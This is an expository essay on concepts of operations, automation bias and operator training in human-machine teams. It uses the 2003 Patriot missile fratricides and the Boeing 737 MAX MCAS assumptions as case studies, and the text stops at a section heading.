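# Operating Concepts and Operator Training as Parts of the Design of Human-Machine Teams

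## What is a concept of operations, and why does it belong to the design?

A concept of operations (ConOps) describes, from the user's side, what a system is for, where and how people will use it, and who does what in normal and abnormal conditions. Engineers write them for spacecraft, weapons, information systems and tram lines. A ConOps matters most when the system is a human-machine team, meaning one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that depend on each other's work.

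Many of the machines now joining human-machine teams have learned autonomy, meaning that they choose actions using a model trained on data instead of rules written by hand. Such a machine comes without a complete list of what it will do, so its safety depends on decisions about where people may run it, who watches it, when they step in and what they have practised. If designers don't make these decisions while the machine can still be changed, a crew will have to make them later with whatever the designers left behind.

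### What the document contains

The best-known outline for a concept of operations is guide 1362 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998). Under the guide, the writer describes the current way of working, justifies the change, describes the proposed system and then uses scenarios to show how it would work. The description of the proposed system covers its environment, the policies that govern its use, limits on staff numbers, and the responsibilities, education and skill level of each class of user.

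*Development of a Concept of Operations for an Autonomous Tram System* (Laarni and Väätänen, 2023), for example, bases its concept on interviews with tram drivers and trainers and a workshop with experts on autonomous road vehicles. The table compares this concept with the items that matter most for safety.

| Item | What it settles | In the tram concept |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | What the system is for | Carrying passengers through city traffic |
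| Operating envelope | The conditions in which people are meant to use the system | Tracks only partly separate from cars and pedestrians; seasonal effects such as leaves under the wheels |
| Roles | Who does what | Trams drive, control-centre operators watch the fleet, a shift supervisor backs them up |
| Authority to act | Who may decide, and who may overrule whom | One option: the tram drives itself and the operator steps in at its request |
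| Staffing | How many people, with what skills, for how many machines | Six arrangements, from one operator with one tram to several operators with mixed fleets of trams, trains and shuttles |
| Normal and degraded modes | How work goes on when all is well, and when it is not | Poor conditions may call for long, continuous intervention by operators |
| Handovers | How control or a task passes from one party to another | An overloaded operator forwards tasks to the shift supervisor |

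For road vehicles, engineers call the operating envelope the operational design domain. A degraded mode is operation with a sensor, link, function or crew member missing or unreliable. The staffing row concerns fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively at once. The tram concept gives six arrangements but no figure for how many trams one person can handle. It also sends overflow work to the shift supervisor, which helps when one operator is busy but may not help in a snowstorm, when all of them are. This gap is understandable because Laarni and Väätänen describe their concept as high-level and suited to an early phase of development, but somebody still has to fill it before the trams run.

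Such gaps can be found by writing scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how the system and its users behave in given circumstances. IEEE calls for scenarios for every mode and every class of user, with variants for heavy load, exceptions and degraded operation. Their number and level of detail depend on the perceived risk. NASA's similar *Concept of Operations Annotated Outline* adds operator error to the list of abnormal conditions, alongside equipment failures and unexpected environments. These scenarios are meant to reveal safeguards that the design still lacks.

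The 1998 outline has no heading for authority to act or for handovers between person and machine, so a writer has to fit them in under policies and under interactions among users. This probably reflects the outline's age, since it treats software as something people use rather than something that acts beside them. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) are more direct in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, reasoning that because people remain accountable for how the system performs, they must be able to stop it, redirect it, change its level of autonomy or take manual control.

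### Where it came from, and what it is not

The idea comes from systems engineering, the discipline of making many parts work as a whole. R. J. Lano of the contractor TRW wrote the first documented account of it in 1980, and the American military added it to its standards in 1985. Fairley and Thayer (1997), in *The concept of operations*, report that a revision of the military standard merged the operational concept into a larger design document, and that many users of the standard then paid it too little attention. Both men then helped write the IEEE guide.

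IEEE lists that guide as superseded since 2011 by an international standard on requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has a binding annex on the "system operational concept" and an informative one on the "concept of operations". The split follows a difference in scale. In the definitions collected by an online reference work for systems engineers, SEBoK's *Concept of Operations (ConOps) (glossary)* (2025), the concept of operations describes broadly what an organisation intends to do, while the operational concept describes particular systems as their users see them. In practice, most people still call the system-level document a ConOps, and that older sense is the one that bears on the safety of a given machine.

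The military also uses "concept of operations" to mean a commander's statement of what a force will do. *Illustrating the Concept of Operations (CONOPs) Continuum* (Edson and Frittman, 2010) lists confusion between this meaning and the other, a description of equipment from the operator's viewpoint, among the reasons why so many projects neglect the second. Edson and Frittman cite a 2008 survey with 108 responses from 18 companies, in which a third of the programmes had no concept of operations. In the same survey, 18 per cent of respondents said that, on programmes they had worked on, the concept was complete only after the requirements were. Edson and Frittman's own questionnaire drew six replies, which are too few to prove anything but fit a pattern in which someone usually does write down how people will use the system, but only after it exists.

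The order matters because a document written early can still change the design. A user manual explains how to operate the machine the engineers have built. Fairley and Thayer point out that developers have usually spent considerable time and effort before a draft manual is ready for review, so a major objection from users means major rework. In IEEE's scheme, the scenarios in the concept of operations supply the first draft of the manual and the basis for the acceptance tests. A concept of operations is also separate from tactics. The *CONOPS Template* from DRDO, India's defence research organisation, says that developers want to know the environment and constraints in which equipment must work, not how anyone plans to fight with it. A unit can rewrite its tactics after delivery, but it cannot easily add a second operator's seat or ten more seconds of warning.

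Fairley and Thayer were concerned with systems that fail their users even though every function meets its specification. Staffing and training are obvious places for this to happen, since no single component contains them. IEEE therefore has the writer record what retraining the system will require and how many people, with what skills, an emergency would need. NASA's *Glossary* places the concept in the first phase of a project, earlier than many projects manage, where it prompts the requirements and architecture for the parts of the system that people use.

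### The person who supervises

In most human-machine teams, the machine acts while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. This is called supervisory control. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control chooses a speed and a gap to the car in front, and keeps a foot near the brake.

Whether that driver brakes in time depends on situation awareness, which means grasping what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The driver has to see a van in the next lane, notice that it is drifting, and work out that it will be in front of the car within seconds. The driver also needs a sound mental model, a working picture of how the machine behaves and where it fails. A bad mental model can last a long time. For example, people turn a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster, although a higher setting on an ordinary thermostat only keeps the heating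 on until the room reaches a higher temperature.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. An everyday example is a driver who follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. Good performance strengthens this tendency. *The machine as a partner*, a paper on designing assistants for fighter pilots, notes that operators tend to grow complacent when automation works perfectly in the conditions its makers validated it for, and that the same automation becomes fragile outside those conditions.

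### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants, is the classic account of why supervising automation is hard. It describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

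Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent months only watching may be inexperienced again. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they retrieve often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. The operator also needs to know the plant's present state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. By then something is already wrong, and the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average.

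People also have trouble monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. They also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster, and takes more factors into account, than they do.

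What follows for design depends largely on time. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the machine do it automatically. Where the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In between, thoroughly drilled responses can buy time, at the price of frequent practice on a realistic simulator. These are all choices about the operating concept, and each brings a training requirement with it. Simulators have a limit, though: no one can simulate a fault that no one has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. (A method from later decades, stress exposure training, works on the overload: it explains stress, teaches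 skills for coping with it and then has people practise the task under rising stress.)

The last of the ironies is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. Suppose, for example, that a tram needs human help once every 200 hours, and an operator supervises one tram for 1,600 hours a year. The operator then handles eight interventions a year. If the tram becomes a hundred times more reliable, needing help once every 20,000 hours, the same operator handles one every twelve and a half years. Giving the operator ten trams raises the rate to 0.8 a year, but each intervention now distracts the operator from the other nine. No combination of reliability and number of trams provides both ample practice and undivided attention, so operators have to get their practice outside the job.

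Scattered studies support Bainbridge's argument, but the paper gives no accident rates and no trial of the remedies. The argument's premises concern human memory and attention, and there is no obvious reason why these should work differently when the machine has learned its behaviour. The paper could not address how large the effects are with such machines.

### What changes when the behaviour is learned

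In NASA's glossary, automation concerns which functions go to machines and which to people (a decision human-factors specialists call function allocation), and autonomy concerns where in the system decisions are made. Neither term describes how a machine makes its choices, so a highly autonomous machine can run entirely on rules written by hand.

People can read such rules to learn what the machine will do. If a valve opens whenever pressure passes eight bar, an engineer can check the rule, an instructor can teach it, and an operator can predict what will happen at pressures that have never occurred. A learned pedestrian detector contains no such rule. Its developers show it many labelled images, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. They have to test it to find out how it will respond to a person carrying a large mirror across the tracks. *The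 machine as a partner* identifies this as the main obstacle to certifying such systems, because certification requires an unambiguous account of every element of the code, which a neural network does not provide.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, turn the difference into questions a designer can ask about each point where machine and person meet. How often is the output acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output? Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? Does the machine report a confidence level? Does its performance decline gradually or suddenly at the edge of the operating envelope?

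They apply these to an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. When its input data is near the edge of its envelope, the assistant starts producing sequences that keep changing or that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may then ignore it from then on, or may accept its advice without understanding it. In both cases, the model's behavior has given the controller a lasting habit. Their suggested remedies include training to calibrate trust, a safety margin around the envelope, and a warning when the assistant nears the edge. They concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that validating an envelope remains an open research problem. Because the example is hypothetical, it shows how such failures could spread but gives no evidence of how often they do.

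This makes Bainbridge's problem worse. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but learned systems often do not; Larwood and colleagues note that they routinely lack methods for expressing uncertainty. Bainbridge's operator already could not check in real time whether the computer was following its rules, and the supervisor of a learned machine has no rules to check it against.

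Updates add a further difficulty because, as IEEE warned in 1998, software gives few outward signs of what someone has altered or left unsafe. An engineer who changes hand-written rules can at least list the changed lines and tell the instructors. But retraining a model on new data can shift its behaviour in situations that nobody meant to affect, so the operator's mental model may suddenly be out of date even though the screen looks the same.

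This leads to the testable claim that the same machine can be safe or unsafe depending on its operating concept and its operators' training. A serious rival claim is that safety depends almost entirely on the machine's own reliability, and that operating concepts and training add little. Deciding between them requires cases in which the equipment stays the same while the staffing, the authority to act or the practice changes. One place to look is accidents such as the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, in which American batteries hit friendly aircraft. The answer matters in practice because regulators already require parts of an operating concept, and a safety case that relies on a trained operator depends on the first claim being true.

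## What did the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show?

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against hostile aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van. In the van, two operators watch the tracks that a computer builds from the radar's signals. The computer labels each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else, using rules that programmers wrote by hand. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters.

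During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The case helps in judging how much an operating concept matters because the Army had greatly changed how it used Patriot since the 1980s, and commanders changed it twice more during the war while the equipment stayed the same.

### A mode borrowed from another weapon

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest history. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American defence against ballistic missiles. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer ran the battle. That made sense for a system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space,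 because a missed warhead would be far worse than a mistaken shot.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the rules "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. So when the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies.

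This changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident after the war. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Over the same period, Hawley writes, the Army put less experienced people in its crews and gave them less training, though he gives no figures for either change. He had warned against this course in a 1992 paper, but he did not persuade the officers and developers he spoke to.

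The Army had thus turned an emergency mode into the normal one while preparing its crews less well to supervise it. This seems to have happened gradually. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, describes how each upgrade moved the operator a little further from controlling the weapon toward supervising it. Training, procedures and staffing never caught up with this change in the operator's role.

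### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The best public account of what followed is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them.

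The crew checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, so they fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The board found a long list of contributing factors:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
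- The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge, but it did not have the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought that narrower rules, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better.
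- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms.

The planners of the return routes had also not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

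Several of these are equipment faults, and a working IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown whatever the crew had practised. But the faults would probably have done no harm if the crew had held fire a little longer or had been in touch with someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were. The investigating board could see that the classification rules were too broad because people had written them, whereas a learned classifier would have had no such rules to read.

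Accounts differ on the mode the battery was in. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but the Ministry's summary uses "autonomous" to mean that a battery is working without its normal links to headquarters, not that it fires automatically. The Ministry says the crew decided to engage and then launched. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation likewise found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but they don't specify which incidents.

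However, Hawley writes that after the Tornado was shot down, commanders found a way to let batteries "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that they were already in it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, called the operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". On balance, a person probably launched the missile that hit the Tornado, and the mode was probably semi-automatic. The time available is also uncertain, since Hawley's 2007 review puts it at less than ten seconds rather than a minute.

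### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Pilots were already worried about Patriot. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, had named avoiding Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could keep selecting targets, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready.

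On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status was keeping them from firing. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that finds its target with its own seeker on the final approach. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and the PAC-3 hit White's F/A-18, which was nearby, and killed him.

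Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby arrangement made that mistake easy. It was a new operating concept, improvised during the war, and under it the familiar order to get ready would also cause the batteries to fire. If someone had written out the sequence from a false track to a launch, as the IEEE guide recommends for each mode of operation, they might well have noticed this.

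Hawley is the main source for the claim that the Patriot system was in automatic mode during this incident, and the official findings only partly fit his account. The military inquiry found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The published summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet or which procedures the soldiers broke. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the military took more than 20 months to release these findings.

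In Hawley's account, the computer reported a missile where there was nothing, rather than mistaking the jet for one, and the crews then did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

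### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

American Patriot units made eleven engagements during the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. Some accounts give three incidents out of twelve, but they include the one in which the F-16 fired on a Patriot unit.

The 18 per cent figure depends as much on the number of enemy missiles as on Patriot's reliability. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the war, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all with the same equipment and crews while making the same two mistakes, only 1 per cent of its engagements would have been wrong.

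Designers built the automatic mode for a heavy attack of this kind, in which it makes sense for a crew to trust the computer and fire quickly. In Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly, so a sudden threat on the screen was much more likely to be a mistake. Likewise, when real threats are rare, a learned classifier can have a very low error rate and a large share of its alarms can still be false. Anyone writing the operating concept therefore needs to estimate how many friendly and hostile objects the system will meet, and to revisit that estimate when the mission changes.

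Eleven engagements are also too few to establish an error rate. If they were independent trials, two errors in eleven would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent for the long-run error rate.

### What the investigators blamed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

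They traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. As in the process plants Bainbridge described, designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that neither the crews' training nor their procedures covered this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, both in the control vans and at battalion headquarters.

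The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. It called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up their equipment, as a sequence of tasks with a standard for each. A trainee could meet every standard and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole. Routine drills also cover a narrower and more predictable range of actions than combat demands.

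Hawley's best-known lesson from this is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". If operators can't tell when the computer is wrong, they will approve whatever it recommends, which adds a short delay but no protection. The official mode then matters less than it seems to. A person probably launched the missile that hit the Tornado, and the computer launched the one that hit the F/A-18, but in both cases nobody questioned the computer's classification of the aircraft in time. American policy required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley found that people took this to mean little more than having someone in the seat.

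The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. It thought that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for conditions in Iraq, and that operators had learned to trust the software in a way suited to a heavy missile attack. But two of the three main shortfalls it identified lay largely outside the crew. The encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be left working largely on its own. The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews that acted fast and trusted the software engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

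These investigations agree, but they are not independent, because they examined the same few events and shared documents and briefings. Much of the underlying material is also classified. Hawley was judging a policy that he had opposed for years. His 1992 paper is evidence against a charge of hindsight, and a senior warrant officer from the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Still, Hawley admits that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but weak at predicting when they will make them or how many they will make.

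### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to the authority to fire. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

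The Army made its own changes more slowly. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught crews how to question a classification. It also tried a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could run an engagement. But it did not lengthen training much, and its routine personnel practices kept reassigning operators before they became truly proficient.

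In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, whose team took part. The unit in the test had completed its training events without reaching the performance goals, so the test could not show whether the software or the training was at fault. Hawley makes the same point about tests of this kind in general. The Army's evaluators did conclude that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

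Training problems tended to survive from one version of the system to the next, partly because the Army's rules left crew issues to be sorted out after delivery. When a test exposed a fault in the equipment, the programme manager had to submit a plan for fixing it before the Army would release the system. Evaluators could report training faults to the commands responsible, but they had no authority to demand a plan.

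### The Navy's version

US Navy warships carry Aegis, a system that, like Patriot, tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how an organisation's choices can encourage or discourage automation bias. The table combines their comparison with Hawley's description of Patriot.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a track | By hand or automatically | By hand, or with automatic functions that the crew can switch on separately |
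| Firing | An operator authorises it, or the system fires unless someone stops it | The same two options |
| Doctrine | Automatic engagement as the default (2002) | A preference for human decisions |
| Staffing | Two people in the control van | Several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the system | Warnings that parts of the system may fail, and constant practice |

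The Navy chose a different approach for a similar weapon, which shows that the Army's approach was a choice. The comparison is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer. The Navy's approach did not prevent USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, or USS Gettysburg from shooting down a Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the latter incident to many issues, some of them systemic. Kahn and colleagues do not argue that the Navy's approach is safer, and they warn that both approaches carry risks.

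Estimating the effect of doctrine and training would require knowing how often each system encountered friendly aircraft and how often it engaged them by mistake. Kahn and colleagues don't give these figures for Aegis. The two services also differ in ways that have little to do with doctrine, since a warship has room for more people and equipment than a van and faces different threats in different surroundings.

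The machines also differ somewhat. An Aegis crew can turn on automatic identification in one area and leave the rest to people, whereas Hawley's main complaint about Patriot was that it offered almost no options between manual and fully automatic operation. Aegis's design therefore makes a human-centred doctrine easier to follow.

The contrast in training is also less sharp than it seems. A 1991 Navy manual warned crews that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it told them to assume the contact was an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made much the same assumption.

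The change in the Patriot arrangement in 2003 is in some ways better evidence than the comparison with the Navy, because the equipment and the war stayed the same. Without the new standby arrangement, the order to bring launchers to ready would not have caused a missile to fire, so it is fairly clear that an operating concept can contribute to an accident. But the false track could also have led to a launch under the old arrangement, so the incident does not show that the new one was more dangerous overall.

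### Was it the software all along?

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) offers a rival explanation that puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. The usual method is a "waterfall", in which developers set the requirements first and then design, build, test and deliver in sequence. Operators try the system near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because it produces confusing displays, leaves developers unaware of how people will really use the system, and makes known faults too costly to fix.

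The Patriot record supports much of this. Before the war, tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and exercises had revealed the trouble with IFF, but neither problem had been fixed when the system went to Iraq. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, since they had so little time and information to overrule the computer. On this view, asking for better operators is a way to compensate for bad design.

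For the Tornado, this probably goes too far. The British board thought the computer would probably have corrected itself after a short delay, and a crew can learn to wait when a track looks odd. For the F/A-18, a tactical director who knew what mode the batteries were in could have prevented the launch, as could a display that made the mode impossible to miss. Ding would expect developers to discover the need for such a display if they worked with operators from the start.

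Another of Ding's examples suggests that the two explanations overlap. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Its computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The fault was in the software, but the Army tolerated it because it misjudged how crews would operate the system, which is the kind of mistake a concept of operations is supposed to catch.

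Hawley, whom Ding interviewed and cites often, makes a similar criticism of the waterfall method, so the two disagree mainly about emphasis. Ding also traces the Vincennes shootdown to how the Navy had Aegis developed. If he is right, a shared development method might help explain why both Patriot and Aegis failed, but not why the Army and the Navy used them so differently.

Ding, like Kahn and colleagues, draws lessons for artificial intelligence from these cases by analogy, since neither work tests a learned system with a crew. Their disagreement about emphasis could be tested by giving well-trained and poorly trained crews the same software and the same confusing tracks, then repeating the exercise with improved software. If Ding is right, the better software should prevent many more mistaken launches than the better training does.

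## What happens when a design assumes a human response that nobody has tested?

Designers often count the operator as a safety barrier, something that stops a fault from becoming an accident. An engineer lists the ways a system can fail, judges how bad each failure would be and notes what would limit the damage. If the engineer notes that the pilot will correct the fault, the system's safety depends on a prediction about a person. With Patriot, the Army made such predictions largely by default. Civil aviation engineers write them down, sometimes with a response time in seconds, so they can be compared with what crews did.

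### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. Two MAXs crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and they tended to push the nose up when the plane was already meeting the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down, a kind of adjustment pilots call trim.

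Programmers wrote all the rules for MCAS by hand. It worked only when the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, and on each flight it used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. On both accident flights the sensor's reading was wrong, and MCAS pushed down the nose of a plane that was climbing normally.

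Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's September 2019 recommendations, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could correct it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately use the trim to remove any extra force on the controls. If the trim kept moving, they were expected to follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting power to the trim motor with two switches. Boeing therefore classed the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

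Accounts differ on how quickly Boeing expected pilots to act. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives three seconds to respond, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives four seconds to recognise the problem and complete the procedure. Little evidence supported either number. The committee cites an international panel of regulators that looked for studies supporting guidance on reaction times from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and found none. Two Lion Air crews encountered the fault on consecutive flights, and NDTV reports that both took about eight seconds to respond.

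Boeing did run simulator tests, but they left out most of what made the real failure confusing. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, without simulating a cause. A faulty angle sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produces false airspeed and altitude readings with their own alerts. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom, while the airline pilots had several at once, some of which pointed to a different checklist.

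AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian investigation, adds that Boeing did not consider repeated activations or simulate the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement that MCAS could command at low speed. The claim about simulation is less certain, because the NTSB records that pilots reassessed the hazards in a simulator after Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016.

### One test pilot in two

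Boeing also had a simulator result that should have worried it. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing engineer described in November 2012 how two test pilots had handled a stabiliser runaway during a tightening turn. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and rated the outcome "catastrophic", because by then it was impossible to stop the plane from going too fast.

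The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that training would make pilots quick enough, or assume that some would be too slow and design for a catastrophe. Boeing assumed that training would be enough and rated the failure in that manoeuvre "hazardous". It repeated the ten-second finding six times in internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that anyone passed the finding to the FAA, though Boeing was not required to do so.

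Both airline crews encountered MCAS in a climb, which is less harsh than a tightening turn, so a ten-second delay would not necessarily have been fatal for them. Two pilots are also too few to support any estimate, but when one of them fails, the sensible next step is to test more. Even the better result, a "hazardous" rating, depended on teamwork and on "pilot training to recognize the runaway", according to the documents. Airline pilots got no training on MCAS, and most did not know it existed.

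The rating also affected the equipment. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single part should never lead to a catastrophe, but Boeing's rating for MCAS was too low to require a second sensor. The version of MCAS on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker uses two. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. The issue came up again in June 2016 after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim. Engineers at a review meeting decided against a redesign, partly because "other systems will be reacting to the failure", including warnings such as the stick shaker. The NTSB later concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how such warnings would affect pilots' responses.

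Boeing judged that its software didn't need to compare the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors because it trusted crews to respond correctly if one failed. The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so software that compared them would probably have prevented both crashes, whatever the crews did. Boeing's decision complicates the claim that safety depends almost entirely on the machine, because an assumption about the crews shaped the machine's design.

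### Two crews with the same fault

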